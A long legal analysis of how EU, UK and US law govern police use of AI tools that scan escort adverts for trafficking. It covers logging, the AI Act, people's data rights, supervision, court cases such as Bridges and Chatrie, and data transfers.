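Between January 2022 and August 2025, 16 authorities dealt with at least one such consultation, and nine of them reported consultations about new technologies such as AI and facial recognition. The other 11 authorities dealt with none. It is hard to believe that police in those 11 states introduced nothing risky in more than three and a half years.

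### What the logs must show

Under Article 25, an automated system must log when someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases data. For consultation and disclosure, the log must show the reason, date and time and, as far as possible, who looked at the data and who received them. If an officer searches the adverts for his former girlfriend's number, an inspector should be able to find the search and ask which case it was for.

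One authority told the EDPB that it couldn't clear up some past breaches because automatic deletion had removed the logs. It also could no longer punish some unauthorised searches by officers because prosecutors' preliminary investigations had taken too long.

The unit should therefore keep logs for longer than the 60 days suggested for unmatched adverts. But a log that repeats a woman's phone number and the words "escort advert" would preserve much of what the unit has deleted. The unit could log the coded number instead and give only inspectors the means to trace it.

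### What the AI Act will add

The AI Act sets further requirements for police tools that it classes as high-risk. These include AI tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, evaluate the reliability of evidence, or profile people during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crime. AI tools that assess someone's risk of offending are also high-risk, unless the Act bans them.

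A system that only does preparatory work for a human decision can sometimes be exempt from the high-risk class, but not if it profiles people, as the unit's scoring tool does.

| Tool | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| A score for possible victims | Yes, if it is an AI system that profiles the person advertised |
| A score for possible traffickers | Yes, if it escapes the ban |
| A model that links adverts by writing style | Probably, if police use it to build a picture of someone's movements or behaviour |
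| A search for one face among many adverts | Yes, if the law allows the search at all |
| Photo codes or a fixed count of warning signs | Probably not, because they may not count as AI |

The supplier must test and document a high-risk system and design it so that people can oversee it. The police force must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary skills, training and authority, including the freedom to reject the system's results. When software identifies someone by their face from a distance, two people must separately confirm the match before police act on it, unless this requirement is disproportionate for police work under EU or national law.

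Before first using a high-risk tool, a public body must also assess its effects on fundamental rights. The assessment covers how long and how often the body will use the tool, which groups it may harm, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. Much of this overlaps with the LED's impact assessment, and the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amends the AI Act, lets police refer to the relevant parts of that document or copy them. Even so, the unit should check that its LED assessment covers more than harms to data. For example, a woman who loses her flat after a police visit is seriously harmed even if every record about her is accurate and secure.

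The Act also requires registration in an EU database, but police entries go into a section that the public can't read. In the study by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues, EDRi asks states to publish the technical details, data sources and impact assessments of police systems. Police have good reason to keep the exact scoring rules secret, but not to hide a tool's existence, general purpose or error rate.

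#### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the main duties for the police tools described above from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. EU legislators attributed the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

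If a supplier put a tool on the market before 2 December 2027, police and other public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The duties apply earlier only if someone significantly changes the tool's design after the 2027 date. The market date is that of the first sale of that type and model, so a force could buy an unchanged copy in 2029 and still have until August 2030. A tool first sold in January 2028 must comply at once.

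This gives suppliers a reason to sell early and change little, which is a problem for software that needs regular correction. The delay doesn't affect the Law Enforcement Directive, so the unit needs its impact assessment and logs now.

Article 4a of the AI Act, a new provision that already applies, allows the use of sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if artificial or anonymous data wouldn't work. The unit could rely on it to compare error rates for different ethnic groups. The unit would still have to meet the LED's conditions, prevent other parties from accessing the data and delete them once it had corrected the bias.

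### How would a woman learn that her advert was scored?

A person might never learn that police have processed her data. Article 13 of the Law Enforcement Directive requires police to publish general information, including who the controller is, why it processes data and how to complain. In "specific cases" they must also tell the person the legal basis, the storage period and the recipients, particularly if they collected the data without her knowledge. The directive doesn't define these cases, and police may delay or omit the additional information to protect an investigation.

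EDRi wants police to give people this information in every case, without waiting for a request. Doing so for 200,000 adverts would be difficult, and it would sometimes be dangerous because a partner or trafficker might read a message the police sent to a woman's phone. It would be safer for police to publish a clear notice that they copy adverts from escort websites. If an officer opens a file on a woman, the force should inform her individually once this no longer endangers her or the investigation.

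If she sees the notice, she can use several rights:

- Access, under Article 14: she can ask whether police hold her data and obtain the data, their source if known, the purpose, the recipients and the storage period. Her score is personal data, so the right covers it.
- Correction and deletion, under Article 16: she can have wrong facts corrected and unlawfully processed data erased. She can't demand a lower score merely because she disagrees with it, but if the software relied on an advert that used her stolen photograph, the unit should correct the link and recalculate.
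- Help from the supervisory authority, under Article 17: if police restrict her rights, she can ask the authority to exercise them for her.

From December 2027 at the earliest, the AI Act may also help. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them, although other laws can restrict this right. The right wouldn't cover a score that nobody used for such a decision.

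#### The risk of asking

Making a request can give the police information they didn't have. Suppose the unit knows a woman only as "Bella" and has her phone number. If the police reasonably doubt who is making the request, they may ask for more information to confirm her identity. If she sends a copy of her passport, they can link her real name to her adverts.

The unit could instead send a code to the number in the advert and accept the code as proof. That would keep her name private, but a trafficker who controls her phone could find out that police had flagged her. Because no method removes both risks, the unit could offer a choice between the code and a request through the supervisory authority. It should not use identity documents from these requests in its investigations.

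Under Article 15, police may refuse people access to their data if this is necessary and proportionate, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation. They normally have to give written reasons, but can omit these if they would cause the harm the refusal is meant to prevent. Police have a serious argument for giving everyone the same neutral answer, because if they refused only suspects, a trafficker could learn from a refusal that he is a suspect.

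But a permanent neutral answer would defeat the right of access for everyone else. Recital 44 requires police to examine each case. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues found that all five states they studied restricted people's rights too broadly, sometimes by excluding whole categories of data without individual checks. A better rule would allow a neutral answer for a few months, then require the full answer unless an officer can justify further secrecy in that case.

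### When the authority looks at the file for you

In C-333/22 (2023), the Court of Justice considered access to personal data through a supervisory authority. A Belgian man had failed to get a security clearance for his work because records showed he had taken part in ten demonstrations. When he later asked to see his data, the body that supervises Belgian police data answered only that it had carried out the necessary checks.

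The Court held that the authority's answer was a binding decision, so the person who received it could challenge it in court. Under Article 17, an authority must at least tell the person that it has made the checks and that they can go to court. National law must let the authority say more where this wouldn't harm the interests that justify secrecy. If those interests prevent a fuller answer, a judge must still be able to examine the reasons and evidence behind the decision.

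Belgian practice has changed little. The Belgian authority told the EDPB that it can still give only the standard answer. In 2025 the Brussels Court of Appeal held that only the legislature could introduce direct access. Poland hasn't implemented Article 17 at all, according to the Polish authority.

A judge who sees the file can protect the woman in the adverts from an obviously unlawful entry, but may not notice that the software has wrongly matched her with someone who used the same photograph. She could spot that mistake at once if she saw the advert. Checks by an authority are therefore a poor substitute for a person's own access to the data when secrecy isn't essential.

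### What have authorities done about breaches?

Greek police obtained handheld devices that could recognise faces and fingerprints during identity checks. The digital-rights organisation Homo Digitalis successfully challenged the devices without having to prove that one had misidentified a particular person. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues report that the responsible ministry hadn't consulted the supervisory authority, carried out an impact assessment or clarified the legal basis. Duties that apply before a tool is used are valuable because an organisation can show that a document is missing much more easily than it can show what happened to people who don't know that police hold their data.

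In October 2024 the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, reprimanded the interior and justice ministries over the TAJ, a criminal-records file that police had used for years and also search by face. Courts and prosecutors had not reliably reported acquittals and dropped cases to the file's managers, so it could still show those people as suspects. Officials also consult the file when they vet people for certain jobs, so an outdated entry can stop someone from getting or keeping one. The CNIL ordered the ministries to comply, but French law doesn't allow it to fine the state.

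Other authorities face similar limits. In the EDPB report of January 2026, 16 of the 27 authorities said they could impose fines under the LED and 11 said they couldn't. One complained that its maximum fine for police was much lower than for other public bodies. Fines are a doubtful remedy when one public body pays another, and an order to stop or change the processing matters more to the people whose data is processed.

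Authorities rarely use that power. The report's figures for 26 states show only 18 temporary or permanent limits on processing between January 2022 and August 2025, 11 of them in Belgium. The figures for Estonia and Hungary are incomplete. The low number doesn't prove that supervision is weak, because police may correct a problem as soon as the authority points it out. Most authorities also consider their powers effective.

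More worryingly, one authority said it had taken no measures against some systems that couldn't fully comply with data-protection law because police absolutely needed them for their work, though it agreed alternatives in some cases. This restraint is understandable, since switching off an essential system can endanger people. But it means a force can weaken supervision by coming to depend on a badly designed tool, which is a strong argument for stopping such a tool before officers start using it.

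Authorities also need people who understand the software. Seventeen said they had insufficient resources for LED work, 16 reported inadequate IT resources and nine lacked expertise in police technology. One said it was impossible to keep up with everything that different forces were using or trying out. Belgium's police-data authority has eight or nine staff fully available to supervise 178 local forces, a federal force with 52 entities and two other bodies. With so few staff, an authority will struggle to test whether the error rates in an impact assessment are accurate.

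A woman who suffers harm can also claim compensation under Article 56 of the LED and authorise a non-profit organisation to complain on her behalf under Article 55, but she can use these rights only if she finds out what happened.

### Can a court use unlawfully obtained evidence?

The LED doesn't require criminal courts to exclude evidence that police obtained in breach of it. National law determines whether they do, but it must treat breaches of EU law no less strictly than similar breaches of national law and leave people an effective remedy. The consequences therefore vary by country. A Dutch court, for example, can simply note the breach, reduce the sentence, exclude the evidence or, in extreme cases, end the prosecution.

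The Court of Justice set a limit in C-670/22 (2024), which concerned EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals. French police had infiltrated the service and collected users' messages. German prosecutors obtained the data on users in Germany through European Investigation Orders, which one EU state uses to request evidence from another. A Berlin court trying a man for drug offences asked whether the orders were lawful and what should happen if they weren't.

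The Court held that a prosecutor could request evidence French authorities already had if a prosecutor could order the same transfer within Germany. It left most questions of admissibility to national law. But under the directive on these orders, a criminal court must disregard evidence if the defendant can't comment on it effectively and it is likely to have a preponderant influence on the findings of fact.

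The European Court of Human Rights likewise asks whether the trial as a whole was fair. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), Turkish courts had convicted a teacher of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly because he had allegedly used the messaging app ByLock. The Court found the trial unfair because he never received the raw data and the Turkish courts didn't properly address his objections to its reliability.

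Suppose the invented unit copied its adverts without a sufficient legal basis and then used them to prosecute a man. If an advert contains his phone number, he can respond by disputing that he placed it. If the main evidence is a model's estimate that he wrote 40 adverts, he needs to know which texts the model compared, which version produced the result and how often that version is wrong. If the prosecution can't provide this, the court has a strong reason to disregard the estimate. *EncroChat* applies directly only to evidence that crosses a border under an investigation order, but the right to a fair trial supports the same approach in domestic cases.

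Evidence that police found because of the adverts is harder to deal with. The adverts might have led officers to a flat where they found a victim and a list of payments. Excluding the list would discourage police from collecting data unlawfully, but it might also let the victim's exploiter go free. EU law doesn't require one answer. A court could reasonably treat an honest mistake about an unclear statute differently from a decision to ignore a supervisory authority's warning.

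Exclusion would also not help the thousands of women who aren't on trial. They need the supervisory authority to order the unit to delete their adverts, except the few the court needs.

### The review of the directive itself

The Commission must evaluate the LED every four years and propose changes if necessary. Its first review, in 2022, found greater awareness of data protection but inconsistent guidance and training, according to *The Law Enforcement Directive (LED)*, a study made to support the second review. The report on the second review was due by 6 May 2026, according to SCL's *EDPB contributes to the LED evaluation and adopts recommendations* (2026).

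The Commission appears to have missed that deadline. EDRi's study, published on 20 May, still described the Commission's evaluation as ongoing, and in September the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency presented its own study as a contribution to the evaluation. The Commission's conclusions and any plans to amend the directive are therefore unclear.

In November 2025, the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, credited the LED with improving awareness, accountability, compliance and data security, but also saw several problems (Wahl, 2025, *Council Gives Input for Review of Data Protection Directive*). In 2021, its main concerns had included data transfers to countries outside the EU (Council of the EU, 2025). At that time, it expected more experience with the directive to help resolve most of the difficulties.

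The Agency's study, *The Law Enforcement Directive*, covers all 27 member states. It identifies problems with how authorities understand and follow the rules, with supervision, and with the role and resources of data protection officers, the police staff who advise their force on these rules. The EDPB adds that these officers may lack training or access to operational information. In the invented unit, the officer could read the impact assessment but might never see how detectives use the scores.

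The Council has the best evidence on how the rules burden police, the supervisory authorities know more about breaches, and EDRi knows more about the difficulties people face when they complain. All of them have an interest in the outcome, but the Agency, the EDPB and EDRi agree that much of the problem comes from how states apply the directive. Amending the directive could clarify when police must consult an authority or inform someone, but it wouldn't give the Belgian authority more staff.

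## How do the rules in the United Kingdom and the United States differ?

British police worked under the LED until the United Kingdom left the EU, and British law still follows most of it. American police have never had a comparable statute. The 200,000 adverts would therefore raise similar legal questions for police in Manchester as for police in the EU, but rather different ones for police in Houston. Many advert-scanning tools come from the United States, so American rules and practices also matter to European forces that buy these tools.

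### United Kingdom: the LED after Brexit

Parliament implemented the LED in UK law through Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 and kept Part 3 after Brexit. Part 3 contains the same principles as the LED, including purpose limitation and data minimisation, and the same strict necessity test for data about someone's sex life.

Unlike the LED, section 35 of the Act makes a person's consent a legal ground for police to process their sensitive data. Without consent, the processing must be strictly necessary and meet a condition in Schedule 8. Either way, the force needs a policy document. The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, relies most on a condition that covers both statutory and common-law purposes. Some police powers come from common law, which judges have developed, and have never appeared in a statute.

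The EU Charter no longer applies in the UK, and UK courts don't have to follow Court of Justice rulings made after 2020. The courts may still find the Bulgarian fingerprint cases persuasive, but they could read "strictly necessary" more loosely. The European Convention on Human Rights still binds the UK.

#### What changed in 2025

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened two of the rules that matter most for analytical tools. Part 3 used to ban significant decisions based solely on automated processing unless a law required or authorised them. According to *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025), guidance from the ICO, the UK's supervisory authority, police may now take such decisions in more circumstances if they apply safeguards. In some cases an officer must reconsider the decision even if the person hasn't asked, which helps people who don't know that software made it.

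The invented unit would gain less from this than other police teams would, because nearly everything in an escort advert is sensitive data. If a decision relies even partly on such data, police still need explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. This restriction is weak if a common-law power counts as a law that "authorises" an automated decision, but it isn't clear whether it does.

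The second change is that, since August 2025, British police have not had to log why someone consulted or disclosed data, though they must still log the date, the time and, as far as possible, the person. The unit should keep recording reasons anyway. Doing so takes time, and an officer who looks up a former girlfriend is unlikely to enter the real reason, but a false reason is useful evidence because an inspector can compare it with the case file.

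These changes raised doubts about the EU's adequacy decisions for the UK, in which the European Commission accepts that the country protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. One decision covers the GDPR and the other the LED. A 2025 legal commentary on Mondaq predicted that privacy campaigners would see the new rules on automated decisions as a lower standard than the GDPR's. The Commission nevertheless renewed both decisions in December 2025, until December 2031. Police in the EU can therefore send data to British police without arranging special safeguards, though the Commission can suspend a decision if British law diverges too far from the EU's.

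#### The *Bridges* case

The leading British judgment on police software is *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, which the Court of Appeal decided in August 2020. South Wales Police had used cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil-liberties campaigner, complained that the cameras had probably scanned him twice, once while shopping in Cardiff and once at a protest. The software deleted his data almost immediately because he wasn't on the list.

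The court still held that the police had interfered with his private life without a sufficient legal framework. The existing law and local policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The judges did not require a new statute, since clearer published policies could set those limits.

The impact assessment failed for a related reason. South Wales Police had assumed that the cameras did not infringe the right to private life, so the assessment did not properly cover the risks or the measures needed to address them. The force had also breached its equality duty, because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes about women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had kept details of the training data secret for commercial reasons, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. Bridges lost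 on two points. The court thought the use of the cameras on those two occasions was proportionate, and it rejected his complaint about the force's policy document for sensitive data.

For the adverts, *Bridges* suggests that a British unit could rely on common-law powers if it published a policy stating which websites it copies, whose data it keeps and when officers may identify someone. Publishing a policy is easier than obtaining the statute the unit would probably need in Germany. But this may not be enough. In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), about a peace campaigner in a police database on "domestic extremism", the European Court of Human Rights had concerns about the database's vague legal basis, though it found a violation because keeping his data was unnecessary. Copying thousands of people's sexual details is also more intrusive than scanning a face and deleting the result at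 once.

#### The Met's Palantir pilot

In 2026 there was a public dispute over the Met's impact assessment for a trial of Palantir software. The trial combined internal records from separate systems to look for misconduct by the force's own staff, and the original contract ran from 1 February to 30 April, according to The Nerve, a news site. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) reported that the trial had grown from a planned 8 to 12 weeks to six months, that the data covered more than 50,000 people and included health information, and that the force had not consulted its workforce.

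The Met, quoted in Newswav's *Police federation consider legal action against Met over use of Palantir*, said in its defence that it already held the data lawfully and that officers, not software, judged individual cases. It also said that the tool had exposed serious misconduct and that three people had been arrested. Those results are relevant to whether the tool works, but already holding the data lawfully is a weak defence, because an impact assessment must also cover what the combined records reveal. A longer trial with more data also requires the risks to be reassessed.

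Whether the complaint about consultation is valid depends partly on which law applies. If the Met was looking for crimes, Part 3 applied, and it doesn't require a force to ask the people affected for their views. If the force was looking for breaches of workplace rules, the UK's version of the GDPR probably applied, which requires consultation where appropriate. A tool that looks for both should meet the stricter rule.

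Central government was not checking the Met's assessment. When an MP asked whether the force had updated it after the extensions, a minister replied that the Home Office, the interior ministry, neither reviews these documents nor holds the information (Parallel Parliament's *Metropolitan Police* (2026)). Oversight is therefore left to the ICO and the courts. The ICO can be effective once it knows about a problem. In October 2026 it reprimanded the Met and issued an enforcement notice because staff had used Auror, a platform where retailers share shoplifting reports, for 18 months without the force's approval. Officers had uploaded details of 179 people, including three children, according to Heaton's *Free to use, never approved* (2026).

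A second Palantir contract would have automated intelligence analysis in criminal investigations, which is much closer to the work of the invented unit, but London's mayor blocked it. Palantir challenged the decision and later settled, according to Law360's *Palantir Ends London Mayor Row Over Blocked £50M Deal*. The staff pilot was still running on 2 December 2026, when Palantir's UK head described it to the London Assembly, according to Jaffer (2026) in *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*. Amin (2026) reported in *Revealed* in September that five forces in the East Midlands had decided to end their own Palantir trial.

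### United States: was it a search?

The United States has no general data-protection statute for police. Congress has instead passed separate privacy laws for matters such as health records and stored communications. States and cities handle most policing, but the federal Privacy Act of 1974 covers only federal agencies, and those that enforce criminal law can exempt many of their files. Nearly two dozen states have consumer privacy laws, but these mainly regulate businesses. In June 2026 a House of Representatives panel was still arguing about a national standard, which Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* called "long-elusive".

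In the United States, the limits on police use of these tools depend largely on the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Government conduct usually counts as a search if it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. A search normally requires a warrant based on probable cause, which is roughly a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. The amendment doesn't restrict police conduct that is neither a search nor a seizure. European law applies to police processing of personal data, so it can regulate much milder intrusions.

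#### Public adverts and company records

In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court said that the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public. An officer who reads an online advert is therefore not conducting a search, and copying 200,000 adverts probably isn't a search either. A defence lawyer would find it hard to win by arguing that a long archive reveals far more than any single advert, because the archive contains only what the adverts disclosed.

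The third-party doctrine covers records held by companies. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his bank's records, because he had voluntarily given the bank the information. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to dialled phone numbers. American police can therefore often find out who pays for the phone number in an advert without a warrant, though statutes usually require a subpoena or another legal order.

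The Court began to limit the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that obtaining seven days of location records from a mobile-phone company was a search, because such records reveal a great deal about people, who can hardly avoid creating them.

The US Supreme Court clarified the limits in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia, police obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place. Google first supplied anonymous location data for every phone within 150 metres during the hour around the robbery. Officers narrowed the list, got more data about the remaining phones, and then received three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

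The government argued that two hours of data revealed little and that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Google's location service. Six of the nine justices rejected the claim that no search had taken place. The majority refused to set a minimum duration, since even a short trace can show a visit to a clinic or a lawyer. They also held that people don't give up their privacy by using ordinary features of a phone. But the Court left a lower court to decide whether this warrant was valid. Chatrie may gain nothing, because American courts can admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a defective warrant, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains.

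Lawyers read the ruling differently. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, believe it ends the third-party doctrine for sensitive data that people merely store with a digital service. Resch, in *Surveillance for Sale*, stresses that *Smith* and *Miller* formally survive. Both can be right about an escort website, because a poster's private photo archive resembles Google's location records, while her payment for an advert is much more like the bank records in *Miller*.

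*Chatrie* doesn't help much with the adverts themselves. The Court distinguished an older case in which police had followed a car on public roads, where anyone could see it. A travel pattern from public adverts is closer to that car's movements than to those of a phone that goes home with its owner.

#### Buying location data

American agencies can also buy location data. Many phone apps contain code that sends the user's location to a data broker. Others reveal it through advertising auctions, in which software offers advertising space to many bidders. The offer can include the phone's coordinates and its advertising ID, a code that lets companies recognise the device. Bidders can keep this information even if they lose the auction. Resch reports that US border and immigration agencies bought phone locations from the broker Venntel, and that records released to the American Civil Liberties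 Union contained hundreds of thousands of location points.

The agencies argue that *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concerned data that police had forced companies to hand over, whereas a broker sells willingly. It would also be odd if an advertising firm could buy data that detectives couldn't. No court appears to have directly decided the question. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that payment shouldn't matter, because the phone's owner did not intend to share her movements with the police in either case. Their argument fits *Chatrie* better than the agencies' does, since the Court looked at what the user had exposed, not how willing Google was. But purchases are secret, so defendants rarely get a chance to challenge them.

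US Immigration and Customs Enforcement also argues that an advertising ID isn't a name or phone number. This offers little protection, because the places and dates in a person's adverts can be used to identify their phone. Suppose a woman advertises in five cities on known dates. If only one phone in the broker's data was in all five on those dates, it is probably hers, and the place where it is located most nights is probably her home.

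Two bills in Congress would restrict these purchases: the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act and the Government Surveillance Reform Act. Neither has become law. Some states have acted:

- Montana became the first state to close the gap in 2025, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, a digital-rights group. Under the Montana Code's *Governmental Entities May Not Purchase Data* (2026), public bodies may generally buy the listed data only under a search warrant or a court-issued investigative subpoena. The Montana Legislature's *SB 282* (2025) put precise location data on that list, along with pseudonymous data, so calling a person by a code doesn't avoid the rule.
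- Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia ban the sale of precise location data, as EFF reported in August 2026. These laws cut off the supply instead of regulating the police.

State laws generally can't bind federal agencies, so a federal agency can still buy data about someone in Montana.

In the EU, buying data is a form of collection like any other, so police would need a law that specifies the data and the purpose. Records of movements that reveal visits to a clinic or to clients are sensitive data, so the purchase would also have to be strictly necessary. The broker would need its own legal ground under the GDPR for selling the data. A bulk purchase seems unlikely to pass all three tests.

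### When a European force buys an American tool

A tool that was lawful to build in the United States may still be unsuitable for European police. In *Using US Artificial Intelligence to Fight Human Trafficking in Europe*, Lannier argues that importing American tools also imports American policy. US law recognises trafficking for both forced labour and commercial sex, but the tools focus on sex trafficking, especially of children. European authorities pay more attention to labour exploitation. Definitions also differ within Europe. Coercion is part of the basic definition of trafficking in France and Spain, whereas in Belgium it only makes the offence more serious.

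The warning signs in these tools also come largely from American prosecutions and experts. Most US states prohibit sex work, and Lannier finds that many developers barely distinguish it from trafficking. A tool built this way could flag lawful sex work in the Netherlands. American developers had no reason to build the LED's principles into software meant for American police.

A European force could reply that software doesn't decide what counts as a crime. Police remain the controller, prosecutors apply national law, and the LED covers every use of the tool, wherever it was developed. A force can change the warning signs, retrain the model on local cases and switch off functions it doesn't need. Lannier partly accepts this, since the article's warning about sovereignty concerns tools that nobody has specifically adapted. Building a tool in Europe doesn't guarantee better results either, because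 European developers can also choose poor warning signs.

The reply is convincing for linking software, because two adverts with the same phone number match in Lyon just as they do in Houston. It is much less convincing for risk scores, which depend on somebody's idea of what trafficking looks like. Retraining a scoring model needs reliable local cases, which most forces lack, and a supplier that keeps its method secret may not let the force inspect it. After *Bridges*, a British force could not accept that secrecy as a reason for failing to test for bias. Article 11(3) of the LED bans discriminatory profiling, so Lannier goes too far in writing that the LED offers no protection against discriminatory results. But discrimination is hard to prove when nobody outside the company knows how the tool works.

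#### Sending data abroad

No data leaves the EU if an imported tool runs on the force's own servers and only the force's staff can open the data. If the supplier stores the adverts on American servers, or its engineers can view them from the United States, the force must also follow the LED's rules on transfers.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 35 | The transfer is necessary for a criminal-law purpose and normally goes to a competent authority. If another EU state supplied the data, it must normally agree first |
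| 36 | An adequacy decision allows transfers without special authorisation |
| 37 | Without one, police need appropriate safeguards, either in a binding agreement or after their own assessment of the circumstances |
| 38 | Without either, police may transfer data in specific situations, for example to protect someone's life |
| 39 | Police may send data directly to a company or other private recipient abroad only in individual, specific cases, and only if strictly necessary |
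| 40 | The Commission and member states must cooperate with other countries on data protection |

The UK has an adequacy decision under Article 36, but the United States doesn't. In 2016, the EU and the United States signed the Umbrella Agreement, which sets protections for data that their authorities exchange to fight crime. The agreement can help to satisfy Article 37, but it doesn't itself authorise any transfer. A European detective could rely on its protections when sending an American detective the adverts connected with one suspect.

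Storing all 200,000 adverts with an American company is much harder to justify. Article 39 might let the unit ask a foreign website about one girl in immediate danger, but a permanent data feed isn't an individual case. The supplier could argue that it is only the force's processor, so the force isn't giving the data to anyone else. That argument is risky because Article 35 refers to recipients that are competent authorities. The unit should keep the data in Europe and block remote access, or give the supplier's engineers artificial adverts to work with.

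### The 200,000 adverts under three systems

Suppose three units, one in an EU state, one in England and one in Texas, run the same project with the same software.

| Step | EU state | England | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying every advert | Needs a sufficiently specific law | Common-law powers and a clear published policy may be enough | Probably not a search, so no warrant |
| Linking the adverts | The law must cover it, and it must be strictly necessary | Also strictly necessary, but recent EU rulings don't bind the courts | No general federal limit |
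| Scoring posters as possible traffickers | The AI Act may ban it | The AI Act doesn't apply, but Part 3 does | No general federal ban |
| Comparing adverts with police files | Each new purpose needs authority in law and must be proportionate | Much the same | Few general limits on reusing lawfully obtained records |
| Buying phone locations | Very hard to justify in bulk | Also hard to justify | Unsettled under the Fourth Amendment |
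| Deleting unmatched adverts | Required once the unit no longer needs them | Required once the unit no longer needs them | No general federal duty |

The result for the English unit differs mainly at the first step, because the unit might start without a specific statute. The Texas unit can go much further, copying the adverts, keeping them for years and comparing them with old case files without ever having to explain to a judge why it needed them. A woman who wanted to know what the Texas unit held about her would depend on public-records law, which often protects investigative files from disclosure.

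American law becomes more demanding when officers want to enter a home or search a phone. They normally need a warrant, and if only 15% of a tool's flags are correct, a flag alone would probably not establish probable cause. If officers search unlawfully, a criminal court will often exclude the evidence, subject to exceptions such as good faith, whereas the LED leaves exclusion to national law. A defendant in Texas may therefore have a stronger remedy for an illegal search than a defendant in some EU states.
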